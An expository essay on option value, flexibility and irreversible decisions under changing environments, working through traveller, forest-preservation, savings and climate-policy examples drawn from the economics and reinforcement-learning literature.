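# Option Value and Irreversibility When the Environment Changes

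## Options, irreversibility and the ways an environment can change

Option value is the worth of being able to choose later instead of now. Economists use the idea to explain why people hold cash and why firms put off investments they cannot undo. Ecologists study the same problem in animals that can live on several foods, and computer scientists in machines that plan ahead. Keeping options open usually means accepting delay, upkeep or a lower payoff today. Whether that is worthwhile depends a good deal on what may change before the later choice.

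A small example illustrates most of the problem. A trader with a load of goods must choose between two roads. One leads in a day to a harbour town, where the goods sell for 10. The other leads in a day to a junction, from which one road runs east and another west, each to a market town a further day away where the goods sell for 12. Snow may close one or both of these onward roads, and the trader finds out only at the junction, when it is too late to turn back. The trader can therefore take a certain 10 at the harbour, or accept a day's delay and some risk of selling nothing for the chance of a better price.

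Computer scientists call larger versions the Canadian Traveller Problem. *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015) uses a version in which a traveller knows the map and the probability that each road is passable, but learns whether a road is passable only on reaching one of its ends. The traveller looks for the plan with the shortest expected journey.

### Options, flexibility and commitment

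An option is a future course of action that a present choice leaves available. The trader at the junction has up to two, and the trader in the harbour has none. Flexibility is the range of later choices that a present choice leaves open at acceptable cost. The definition includes cost because a trader with a month to spare could always walk back from the harbour and start again. An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only at a prohibitive cost.

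Commitment means deliberately giving up later choices in exchange for a payoff or an effect on others. A trader might buy a non-refundable coach ticket to the eastern town because it is cheap, or sign a contract to deliver there so that the buyer stops looking for other suppliers.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one item from it. He used "preference for flexibility" to mean that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. On that assumption, an extra option never makes people worse off if they give up nothing to get it. The hard cases are those where people must give something up for an option, or where having fewer options changes what other people do.

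*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) gives a reason not to add a separate bonus for flexibility when valuing an action. It starts with an example from the economist George Stigler, in which two factories reach their lowest cost at the same output. The first is cheaper at that output, but its costs climb faster on either side, so the second is the flexible one. The paper defines the brittleness of an action as the expected gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in each outcome, and proves that the least brittle action is the one with the highest expected utility. The best payoff in each outcome does not depend on which action the decision-maker picks, so minimizing the expected gap is the same as maximizing the expected payoff.

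A decision-maker who has listed the outcomes and their probabilities doesn't need to add a bonus for flexibility, provided the expected value includes the value of later choices. That value depends on what the decision-maker will know when making them. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) ties the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. Economists use the separate term quasi-option value for the value of later information when the irreversible step has not yet been taken.

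### The journey as a decision process

The standard model for such calculations is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function, *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of arriving in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. In the trader's case, a state is the trader's location, together with the news about the roads once the trader has it. The actions are the roads to take, and the rewards are the sale prices. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future.

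A policy assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. "Go to the junction, take the east road if it is open and otherwise the west" is a policy. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the usual formulation, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ and so on, where *R*₁ is the next reward. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also uses this formulation.

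Suppose γ is 0.9 and each onward road is open with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Both are shut with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the junction is worth 0.9 × 12 × 0.96, or about 10.4, which is more than the harbour's 10. With only the east road, the junction would be worth 0.9 × 12 × 0.8, or about 8.6, and the trader should go to the harbour. The west road makes the junction the better choice, even though the trader uses it on only 16 journeys in 100. This is true only because the roads close independently. If one storm shuts all the roads or none, the junction is worth about 8.6 however many roads leave it.

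### Four kinds of change

Everything so far has assumed a fixed transition function. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls an MDP stationary if its dynamics stay the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise. Much of the theory of options assumes a stationary MDP, including the power-seeking theorems, which concern whether most goals favour keeping options open. Change in the transition function over time is called drift, but "the environment changes" can mean several different things.

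**A known schedule.** The trader knows the date and knows that the east road shuts every year on 1 December. The transition function depends on the date, but the trader can make the date part of the state. "Junction on 30 November" and "junction on 1 December" are then different states, and the rule linking states never changes. Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* to turn a railway timetable into a fixed map. A train that leaves one station at time τ and takes *d* hours becomes a link from the pair (first station, τ) to the pair (second station, τ + *d*), and other links represent waiting on the platform.

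Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can miss a reward when it cannot see how much time remains. In their Last Moment problem, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump, once, for a reward of 1. The jump is irreversible and lands the agent in a trap, where it receives −1 on every later step. The total reward from jumping therefore depends on the time left: 1 with one step left, 0 with two and −1 with three. An agent that can see how much time remains waits until the last step and then jumps. An agent that cannot see the time does best never to jump.

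**Random movement under a fixed law.** Prices in the market towns go up and down, but the odds and the typical size of the moves, called volatility, stay the same. The current price is part of the state, and the rule is again fixed. Min and Russo (2023) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that the terminology is confusing. People who study learning call such an environment non-stationary because the prices differ from day to day, while a probability theorist may call the same price process stationary because its law stays the same.

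**Switching between regimes.** Some environments switch between several sets of dynamics, called regimes, such as a mild spell and a hard frost. Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a small number of hidden regimes, each a separate MDP, where the probability of the next regime depends only on the current one. If the trader can see the regime, the pair (place, regime) can serve as the state.

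**Change whose law is unknown.** The trader knows that conditions will differ next year and has no idea how.

The first three can often be rewritten as a fixed environment in this way, but doing so has drawbacks. One is a larger model, since a year of dates turns the trader's five places into 1,825 states. Sometimes the extra states are wasteful. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) deals with background conditions that stay the same for a whole run. In that case the enlarged model consists of unconnected copies, so separate smaller models are more compact. In other cases, including the date makes planning easier. Bellitto and colleagues found a fast algorithm for the version in which travellers learn of a cancellation only when the train is due, although the ordinary problem with roads is very hard. Once a train's time has passed, it no longer matters whether it ran, so the traveller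 has less to remember. Including the date also means that no state ever recurs. Every move is irreversible in that literal sense, because the trader can return to the junction but not to the junction on 30 November.

The regime may also be hidden. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the general result that a changing MDP is equivalent to a fixed one whose state includes the time. If the agent cannot observe the time, it faces a fixed but partially observed problem. A decision-maker who knows how the regimes switch can keep updating a probability for each regime and use those probabilities as the state for planning, which is how *Regime Switching Bandits* (2020) sets up its ideal planner. But the probabilities vary continuously, so the planner no longer has a finite list of states to work through.

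An agent that does not know the switching rule is worse off. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) proves that a standard learning method then settles on the best policy for an averaged environment, with each regime weighted by its long-run share of the time. It also proves that in the worst case no method of guessing the regime from past states and actions beats chance. This second proof uses regimes that all share one transition function, so it shows that identification can fail but not how often.

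The value of having several options depends partly on whether they close at the same time, which the average availability of each option doesn't show. Suppose a storm always closes either the east road or the west road, each half the time. A trader who knows only that each road is open half the time, and assumes the closures are independent, values the junction at 8.1 and heads for the harbour instead. But one road is always open, so the junction is worth 10.8.

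When the law is unknown, the date can still be added to the state, but this doesn't help because the agent sees each dated state at most once and has nothing to learn its transitions from. Both Amiri and Magnússon and *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* treat learning under arbitrary change as impossible. Learning becomes possible with some limit on the change, such as a maximum rate or an environment that stays fixed between occasional breaks. Such limits don't always hold. For example, rival traders who are themselves learning the roads will shift the dynamics in ways that depend on what everyone does.

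An environment can also change in ways nobody thought to list. Chávez and Shachter call uncertainty about variables the decision-maker has defined "Small World" uncertainty, and the rest "Large World". In their example, a party crossing a river has plans for a snapped oar and a thunderstorm, but the boat springs a leak. They do not think anyone can compute flexibility against Large World events, and hope only that performance under the listed uncertainties gives some clue.

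### What change does to an option

Change alters what each option pays, it alters which options stay open, and it makes old information stale. These effects need separate treatment, because they push the trader in different directions. (Learning methods, too, react differently to different changes. Wibowo and colleagues found that their ranking varied with the part of the environment that had shifted.)

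Payoffs are the first thing that can vary. Suppose both onward roads are certain to be open and the price in each market town is 6 or 18 with equal chance, independently, so that the average is still 12. The trader hears both prices at the junction. The better price is 18 three times in four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 15, and the junction is worth 13.5, compared with 10.8 when prices are steady. The gain disappears if the two prices rise and fall together, because the better one then averages 12, or if the trader has to choose before hearing the prices. Variation raises the value of flexibility when it changes which option is best and the agent can see this in time.

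Min and Russo found a similar divide in simulations of a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The payoffs of two actions shared a large, fast variation, and each also had a slower variation of its own. Over 1,000 periods of one run, the better action changed only five times. Across many runs, the performance of the learning algorithms depended on the slower, separate variation and hardly at all on the shared one. Nothing in a bandit problem is irreversible, so these results are evidence about how hard it is to track the best option but don't measure how much an agent loses when an option is permanently gone.

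Closures favour flexibility less. If prices are again steady at 12 and each road is open with probability *p*, two roads are worth 10.8 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) and one road is worth 10.8 × *p*, so the spare road adds 10.8 × *p* × (1 − *p*). It adds nothing when the roads never close and the most, 2.7, when each is open half the time. But the junction's total value falls as *p* falls, and below about 73 percent the harbour is the better choice. The trader should therefore choose the harbour when each road is open half the time, even though the spare road adds the most value then. The risk of losing options is a reason both to hold several and to stop relying on them, and which reason is stronger depends on what the trader can get by settling now.

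Staleness is the least obvious of the three. In the ordinary Canadian Traveller Problem, a road's status never changes, so a road the traveller has seen open remains a reliable way out. Bellitto and colleagues give an example in which the traveller must remember such a road to choose the right second move. They contrast this with an older model in which an open road may close later. In that model, having seen a road open doesn't help the traveller predict whether it is still open, so the traveller need remember only the closed roads. Both are worst-case models, in which an opponent picks the closures. When roads change by chance instead, a sighting loses its value gradually and may later regain it. Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that adapt by consulting a record of past experience in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They note that old evidence can mislead after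 a change and become useful again when a former regime returns.

The value of flexibility depends on how quickly news goes stale. Suppose again that the market prices are 6 or 18, and that each night each price stays the same with probability ρ and is otherwise drawn afresh. The trader hears both prices at home and again at the junction, and reaches the market one night after that. A coach company sells a non-refundable ticket through to one of the two towns, which saves 0.5 but is available only at home. News from home is two nights old on arrival, so choosing by it brings an average price of 12 + 3ρ². News from the junction is one night old and brings 12 + 3ρ. After discounting, the freedom to choose at the junction is worth 2.7 × ρ × (1 − ρ), which exceeds 0.5 only when ρ is between about 25 and 75 percent. Outside that range, the trader should buy the ticket. If prices rarely change,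 the news from home will still hold on arrival, and if they change almost every night, even the news from the junction will be nearly useless by then.

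## Why the prospect of learning favours reversible choices

The trader at the junction gains from having two roads because news about them arrives before the choice. Two papers built a theory of irreversible choice on this timing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both concluded that planners who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to take irreversible actions. Planners who ignore that prospect and replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often.

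### The forest example

A planner must decide whether to develop or preserve a forest over two periods, now and later. Development yields 10 in each period and is irreversible. Preserving the forest yields 7 now. In the later period, it yields 20 if a plant that grows there proves to have a medical use, which has a probability of 0.4, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 1.

Developing now brings 10 + 10 = 20. Suppose the planner preserves the forest now and learns nothing more about the plant. Preserving it again later would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, which is less than the 10 from development, so the planner would develop it then. The total is 7 + 10 = 17, so developing now is better.

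Now suppose that researchers will find out whether the plant is useful before the later choice. The planner can then preserve the forest if it is and develop the land if it isn't, which is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 on average. Preserving now is therefore worth 7 + 14 = 21, more than developing now. The prospect of learning has reversed the choice, even though the payoffs and probabilities are unchanged. Preserving now was worth 17 without that prospect, so the quasi-option value is 21 − 17 = 4.

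Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this quantity as a shadow tax on development. A planner who has ignored the prospect of news can correct the calculation by subtracting 4 from the value of developing now, which leaves 16 against 17 for waiting. The tax doesn't always rule out developing now. If development yielded 12 now instead of 10, its total would be 22, and the planner should go ahead even with the researchers at work. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs in the usual way.

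### The premises

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the assumptions behind the result, one of which is that development is irreversible. If the planner could restore the forest at no cost, the researchers' findings would be just as useful after development as after preservation. Developing now would then bring 10 + 14 = 24, against 21 for preserving. In this example, preservation is still the better choice if restoration is possible but costs more than 7.5.

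The planner also knows the current benefits of each choice and is unsure only about future ones. Benefits are assumed to rise in proportion to the area developed, so if one hectare is worth developing, all of them are, and the planner need only compare developing everything with developing nothing. This assumption matters because, as Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value*, some of the conclusions need changing when the planner can choose any level of development in between. In such cases, whether better information favours preservation depends on a mathematical condition that the economist Larry Epstein published in 1980.

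Finally, what the planner learns later doesn't depend on what they do now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this independent learning. They contrast it with drilling for oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If the planner can learn only by developing, the case for doing some development gets stronger. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning often describes environmental decisions better, since biologists find out whether a plant is useful by studying it, not by clearing the land around it. But they treat this as an empirical question to settle case by case.

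Fisher and Hanemann (1989) illustrate how large the effect can be with a wild perennial relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and that breeders might use to produce a perennial crop. They combined estimates of supply and demand in the American maize market with invented odds of 25 percent that preserving the habitat brings any later benefit and 90 percent that developing it does. The expected later benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. A planner should therefore develop the land only if doing so brings at least $328 million more than preservation in the first period. Because the odds are invented, this isn't an estimate of what the habitat was worth, but it shows that the prospect of learning can matter even when the expected later benefit of development is about four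 times that of preservation.

### Why the result needs no risk aversion

The quasi-option value of 4 comes from making a better choice later, not from a preference for caution. The sums above use only expected values, so a certain 10 counts the same as an even chance of 20 or nothing. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk should therefore want the extra 4.

In this example, preservation is the riskier plan. If the planner will later learn whether the plant is useful, preserving the forest brings 27 if it is and 17 if it isn't, while developing now brings 20 for certain. A planner who disliked risk enough would develop the forest now.

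Economists had already used "option value" for something that does depend on attitudes to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that he and Arrow added "quasi" to distinguish the two. The older option value can be positive or negative, whereas quasi-option value is never negative, for reasons that have to do with information.

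### More precise information

Real researchers make mistakes, so suppose they reach the right answer with probability 0.8, whether or not the plant is useful. They will report a useful plant 44 percent of the time, and after such a report the probability that it is useful rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. After the opposite report it falls to about 0.14. The planner preserves the forest in the first case and develops it in the second, and these choices are worth 12 on average. Preserving now is therefore worth 19, the quasi-option value falls to 2, and the planner should develop now after all. The researchers would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time for preserving now to be the better choice. If they are right between 50 and 60 percent of the time, their work is worth nothing to the planner, who would develop the land whatever they reported.

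Under the statistician David Blackwell's general definition, one source of information is more precise than another if every decision-maker would like it at least as much, whatever their payoffs and initial beliefs. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) explains that this is equivalent to being able to produce the less precise report by garbling the more precise one, which means adding noise unrelated to the truth. For example, reversing a perfect report at random one time in five produces the report that is right 80 percent of the time.

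Another equivalent definition is that more precise information spreads beliefs further without changing their average. A perfect report moves the planner's probability from 0.4 to either 0 or 1, while the less accurate one moves it to 0.14 or 0.73. Both pairs average 0.4 when weighted by how often each value occurs, but the first pair is more spread out.

Blackwell's definition can't rank every pair of sources. One team of biologists might identify every useful plant but also label some useless ones as useful, while another team's only mistake is to miss some useful plants. Neither team's report is a garbled version of the other's, and which team is better depends on what the planner stands to lose from each kind of mistake.

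The definition in terms of beliefs explains why information cannot have a negative value for a single decision-maker. If the planner thinks the plant is useful with probability *p*, the later choice is worth the larger of 20*p* and 10. A graph of this is flat until *p* reaches 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Because the graph only bends upwards, a line joining any two points on it never falls below it. News replaces the planner's belief with one of several possible beliefs whose average is the original belief, so it cannot reduce the expected value.

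The same reasoning works for any set of later actions. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best of several straight lines always has this shape. If *D* and *P* are the later payoffs from development and preservation, the quasi-option value with perfect news is

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

where E means the average over what might happen. In the forest this is 14 − 10 = 4. A less formal argument leads to the same place: the planner could always ignore the news and do what they would have done without it. (With several decision-makers this can fail, because the others may act differently once they know that the planner is informed.)

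Developing now is worth 20 however good the researchers are, because it leaves no later choice for their news to improve. More accurate news can therefore raise only the value of preserving. It can change a decision to develop into a decision to preserve but, under the assumptions above, never the reverse, a result known as the irreversibility effect.

### Three measures of what waiting is worth

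Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with two other quantities. One is the ordinary value of information, which is the planner's best payoff with news minus the best payoff without it. In the forest example, this is 21 − 20 = 1, because a planner without news would develop the land and receive 20. Quasi-option value is larger because it instead subtracts the payoff from preserving the forest without news, even though a planner without news would not preserve it.

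Hanemann showed that the value of information sets a bound on quasi-option value, and his 1989 paper with Fisher states that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information. The table shows why by varying the immediate payoff from development while holding everything else constant. The last column gives a measure from investment theory.

| Development pays now | Best choice now without news | Best choice now with news | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
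|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Preserve | Preserve | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | Develop | Preserve | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | Develop | Develop | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner would preserve the forest even without the prospect of news, the two information values are equal. If that prospect changes the choice from developing to preserving, part of the 4 offsets the loss from not developing at once. If the planner should develop now even with research under way, the news is worth nothing in practice, although it would have been worth 4 to someone who waited.

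The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the other measure in a 1994 book on investment, where they use it to determine how profitable a project must be before a firm should stop waiting. It compares the best the planner can do when free to wait for news with the best the planner can do when the choice is now or never. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that the planner waits, and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the net value of waiting, given that the planner learns.

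A planner who must either develop the forest now or leave it alone forever gets 20 from developing it, or 7 + 8 = 15 from leaving it, so the best they can do is 20. If the planner can wait for news before deciding, the best they can do is 21. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, which is 1.

Either measure leads to the right decision if the planner uses it properly. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value means that the planner should wait. Traeger shows that quasi-option value must be added to a second quantity, which he calls the simple option value. Even without news, a planner who preserves the forest now can still develop it later, which raises the value of preserving from 15 to 17, so the simple option value is 2. The project should go ahead now only if its net present value, the gain from developing now rather than never, exceeds the sum of the two option values. The net present value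 is 20 − 15 = 5 and the option values sum to 4 + 2 = 6, so the planner should wait. A planner who compared the net present value with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly develop the forest, because 5 is more than 4.

Economists took some time to agree that the measures differ. Fisher argued that they were equivalent because most of the terms cancel when both are written in the same notation. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in his proof. One is that the terms cancel only if the planner's best choice now is the same with and without news, which is not true of the forest. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what waiting would gain or lose without any news. For the forest, the pure postponement value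 is 17 − 20 = −3, and adding it to the quasi-option value of 4 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 1.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, replied that the two option values can still coincide if the planner would wait even without news and both measures use the same value for doing nothing now. In Traeger's now-or-never version, they coincide if the project's net present value today is zero or negative and the chance to do it later would be worthless without news.

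A later paper, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), says that Hanemann's bound is wrong because the Dixit–Pindyck value is sometimes the larger of the two. It is larger in the first row of the table, at 5 against 4. But that row doesn't contradict Hanemann, because his bound concerns the value of information, which is 4 there. The extra 1 comes from being allowed to wait at all. When development pays only 6 now, the planner does better to collect 7 from the forest first and develop it later, even without new information. Fisher therefore goes too far when he says that nobody would gain by postponing a decision if they learned nothing in the meantime. A known schedule of payoffs can also make waiting worthwhile, but that gain is not quasi-option value.

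### Learning has to come in time to be useful

If the odds are the same and the planner finds out in time, these sums give a quasi-option value of 4 whether the plant's usefulness is a fixed fact that researchers have yet to discover or something that will change before the later choice. For example, a new disease might make a worthless plant valuable.

If the planner doesn't find out in time, the quasi-option value is zero, however much the environment changes. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* similarly says that there is nothing to gain by delay if nothing can resolve the ignorance. The planner must also be able to act on the news. If a law will forbid any development in the later period, the forest preserved now is worth 15 with or without the researchers, because the planner must keep it whatever they find.

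A wider spread of payoffs helps only someone who learns the outcome in time to act on it, as with the trader's market prices. Suppose the plant would be worth 40 with a probability of 0.2, so that the average is still 8. The quasi-option value with perfect news then rises from 4 to 6, but without news the planner should still develop the forest now.

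## When the prospect of learning does not favour flexibility

In the forest example, the planner developed everything or nothing, and the early choice affected the later period only by limiting the options that remained. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied a wider class of problems and found that the prospect of better information can favour either a more flexible or a less flexible first choice.

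### A general condition

Epstein's model has three dates. A decision-maker first chooses an amount *a*. Some news then arrives about an unknown state of the world *x*, and the decision-maker chooses a second amount *b*. At the last date *x* becomes known, and the payoff is *U*(*x*, *a*, *b*). If *p*(*x*) is the probability of each state in the light of the news, the best expected payoff at the second date is

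*j*(*a*, *p*) = max over *b* of Σ *p*(*x*) *U*(*x*, *a*, *b*).

The condition concerns the derivative of *j* with respect to *a*, which measures how fast this payoff changes as the first choice increases. Better information never lowers the best *a*, for any starting belief or source of news, exactly when this derivative is convex in *p*, meaning that its graph bends only upwards. If the graph bends only downwards, better information never raises the best *a*. If it bends both ways, the effect depends on the decision-maker's starting belief and the kind of news.

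The value of information is never negative because *j* is convex in beliefs. If the derivative of *j* with respect to *a* is also convex in beliefs, information is worth more to someone who has chosen a higher *a*, so better information favours a higher *a*.

Suppose the forest planner can develop any share *a* of the land. Later, the developed share yields 10*a* and the rest yields (1 − *a*) times the larger of 20*p* and 10, where *p* is now the probability that the plant is useful. The derivative of the total yield with respect to *a* is 10 minus the larger of 20*p* and 10. It is zero until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls, so its graph bends downwards and better information favours less development. Perfectly accurate research is worth 4 if the whole forest still stands, 2 if half does and nothing if none does.

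Epstein obtained the same result for a planner who can pave farmland but never restore it, even when the payoffs are nonlinear. A more detailed report changes the planner's first choice only if it separates cases where the planner would build more roads from cases where they wouldn't.

His savings example turns out differently. A person divides their wealth between spending in three periods. Suppose money saved in the first period earns no interest, while money saved in the second either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal chance. Saving more in the first period leaves more choices open later. Whether the person should save more when they expect news about the return depends on their relative risk aversion, α, which measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. With α at 0.5, the best share of wealth to save in the first period rises from 71.9 percent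 without news to 73.8 percent with perfect news. With α at 2, it falls from 71.1 to 70.3 percent. With α at 1, it is the same with or without news.

The news helps the person divide savings between the last two periods. When α is 2, doubling the savings halves the utility gained from the news, because extra spending adds little utility for someone who already has more to spend. The prospect of news therefore leads the person to spend more now. When α is 0.5, doubling the savings makes the news about 41 percent more valuable.

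### What the payoffs must look like

Epstein's condition is hard to check because *j* already contains the best later choice. Salanié and Treich found an equivalent condition on the payoff function *U* itself. When *b* is a single number, there must be two quantities, *d*(*a*, *b*) and *M*(*a*, *b*), that don't depend on the state and that satisfy

*U*ₐ_b + *U*_bb × *d* = *M* × *U*_b

in every state *x*, where the subscripts stand for derivatives. The quantity *d* is the change in the best later choice when *a* rises by one unit. If the equation holds, the sign of *M* + ∂*d*/∂*b* gives the answer: when it is positive everywhere, better information favours a higher *a*, and when it is negative everywhere, a lower one.

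The equation does hold for payoffs that are linear in *x*, because the later choice then depends on the news only through the expected value of *x*. But such functions are exceptional. Salanié and Treich prove that for a payoff function without this special structure, better information raises the first choice under some combinations of beliefs and news and lowers it under others. The effect remains ambiguous even for small changes in beliefs.

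The original irreversibility effect avoids this problem because it assumes a hard constraint. The planner can develop more land later at no extra cost but cannot restore any. In practice, people can reverse many decisions at a cost that rises with the size of the reversal. Salanié and Treich therefore replaced the constraint with smooth adjustment costs and found that the effect no longer held in general.

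Their forest model shows why. A planner who is neutral towards risk cuts a share *a* of the forest now and a share *b* later, and sells the timber at known prices. The remaining share, 1 − *a* − *b*, has an uncertain ecological value *x* per unit. One cost, *C*₁, depends on how much the planner cuts later, and another, *C*₂, on how much forest is left. In this model *M* is zero and

*d* = −*C*₂″ / (*C*₁″ + *C*₂″).

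If *d* is −0.6, for example, the planner cuts 0.6 hectares less later for each extra hectare cut now, so the total loss rises by only 0.4 hectares. Better information favours preservation if the planner can offset less of the early cutting when the forest proves valuable than when it proves worthless.

A hard constraint produces an extreme form of this pattern. If the forest proves valuable, the planner cuts nothing more and cannot make up for any early cutting. If it proves worthless, the planner would have cut every tree anyway, so the early cutting did no lasting harm. With smooth quadratic costs, by contrast, the planner makes up for the same fraction of early cutting whatever it learns, and the prospect of learning has no effect on *a*.

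In general the answer depends on the third derivatives of the costs, which determine how *d* varies with later cutting. If both are negative, better information leads to less cutting now. Costs such as *k*/*s*, which rise steeply as the amount *s* approaches zero, have negative third derivatives, so the irreversibility effect can survive when a smooth cost closely resembles the original constraint. If both are positive, better information leads to more cutting now. For example, if logging crews are scarce, the cost of cutting many trees later may climb ever faster, which gives a planner who may learn that the forest is worthless a reason to start early.

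### What counts as flexible

These results have led to a dispute about the word "flexible". According to Salanié and Treich, Jones and Ostroy call one choice more flexible than another if better information favours it, so learning favours flexibility by definition. The definition is meant to capture the familiar idea of a wide range of affordable later choices. Salanié and Treich reply that better information can favour choices that narrow this range.

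Suppose a workshop must buy a machine before it knows what size of part a customer will need, but can set the machine later, after hearing a forecast. A precise machine earns 10 minus 4 times the square of any error in the setting, measured in millimetres. A tolerant machine earns 8 minus the square of the error. With a poor forecast, the squared error averages 1, so the precise machine earns 6 on average and the tolerant one 7. With a better forecast, the squared error averages 0.25, and they earn 9 and 7.75. Better information therefore favours the precise machine, even though it leaves less room for error: a workshop willing to lose at most 4 through a wrong setting can be only 1 millimetre out with the precise machine, but 2 with the tolerant one. When people expect to make smaller errors, they have less reason to avoid a choice that makes each error more harmful.

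Part of the disagreement is about which costs matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe Jones and Ostroy's definition of flexibility in terms of the cost of moving from one position to another. The workshop can set either machine to any size at no cost, so the two are equally flexible by that definition. Salanié and Treich count the cost of having chosen wrongly, which can differ even when switching is free.

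Counting the later choices that an action leaves open can also be unhelpful. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm buys capital, then hears news about the price of its product, and then hires labour. Its capital doesn't limit how much labour it can hire, yet better information leads it to buy less capital if labour is a good enough substitute and more if it isn't. If doubling both inputs raises output by about 41 percent, the dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 2.

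Narain and colleagues argue that a firm cares about its inputs only because of what they produce, so they measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can reach. That range is widest with little capital when labour is a good substitute for capital, and with a lot of capital when labour is a poor one. By this measure, better information favours the more flexible choice in both cases. The measure is sensible for a firm whose price may change, but it ignores the cost of reaching either end of the range. It also means that nobody can tell which choice is flexible without first working out the technology.

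### Climate policy

Climate policy is a hard case because both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, argued for controlling pollution early, because people can resume polluting if the controls turn out to be unnecessary, but a damaged ecosystem may never recover. Their argument assumes that society can undo its controls. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that abatement equipment may be a sunk investment, whose cost cannot be recovered. The prospect of learning is then a reason both to emit less today, to avoid irreversible environmental harm, and to invest less in equipment that may prove useless.

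A small example shows how these reasons compete. A country can build an abatement plant for 6, now or later, and the plant prevents all harm from emissions once it is running. With probability 0.5, climate damage will be severe, and unabated emissions will cause harm of 4 in the first period and 20 in the second. Without news, the country should build now. If it waited, it would face expected harm of 2 and still build the plant later, for an expected total of 8. If the country will learn the truth before the second period, it should wait, because it will then build only if the damage is severe, and the expected total falls to 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.

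If the country could sell an unneeded plant for its full price, building now would cost 3 on average. If it could instead remove the first period's gas at no cost before it did harm, waiting would also cost 3. Sunk capital adds 3 to the cost of building now, and irreversible emissions add 2 to the cost of waiting. Waiting is therefore better, since it costs 5 and building now costs 6. If the harm from first-period emissions were 8 instead of 4, they would add 4 to the cost of waiting, bringing it to 7, and the country should build at once.

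Emissions also accumulate, so they affect later welfare directly as well as limiting later choices. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. A quadratic example suggests why. Let later emissions *b* bring a benefit of 10*b* − *b*²/2, and let total emissions cause damage of *m*(*a* + *b*)²/2, where *a* is early emissions, *m* is uncertain and *b* cannot be negative. Suppose *a* is 10.

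If the expected value of *m* is 0.5 and news will move it to 0.25 or 0.75, the expected later cost of one more unit of early emissions falls from about 6.7 to 6.3. The prospect of news favours emitting more early on, because a planner who learns that damage is high can compensate by cutting later emissions. If the expected value is 1 and news will move it to 0.5 or 1.5, the expected cost rises from 10 to about 10.8. After bad news the planner would want to emit −2, which is impossible, so early emissions are harder to make up for.

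Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises early emissions in a quadratic model with no lower limit on later emissions. They also show that suitable square-root functions reverse the result. Researchers who choose one of these functions because it is easy to work with may therefore be determining the direction of the effect.

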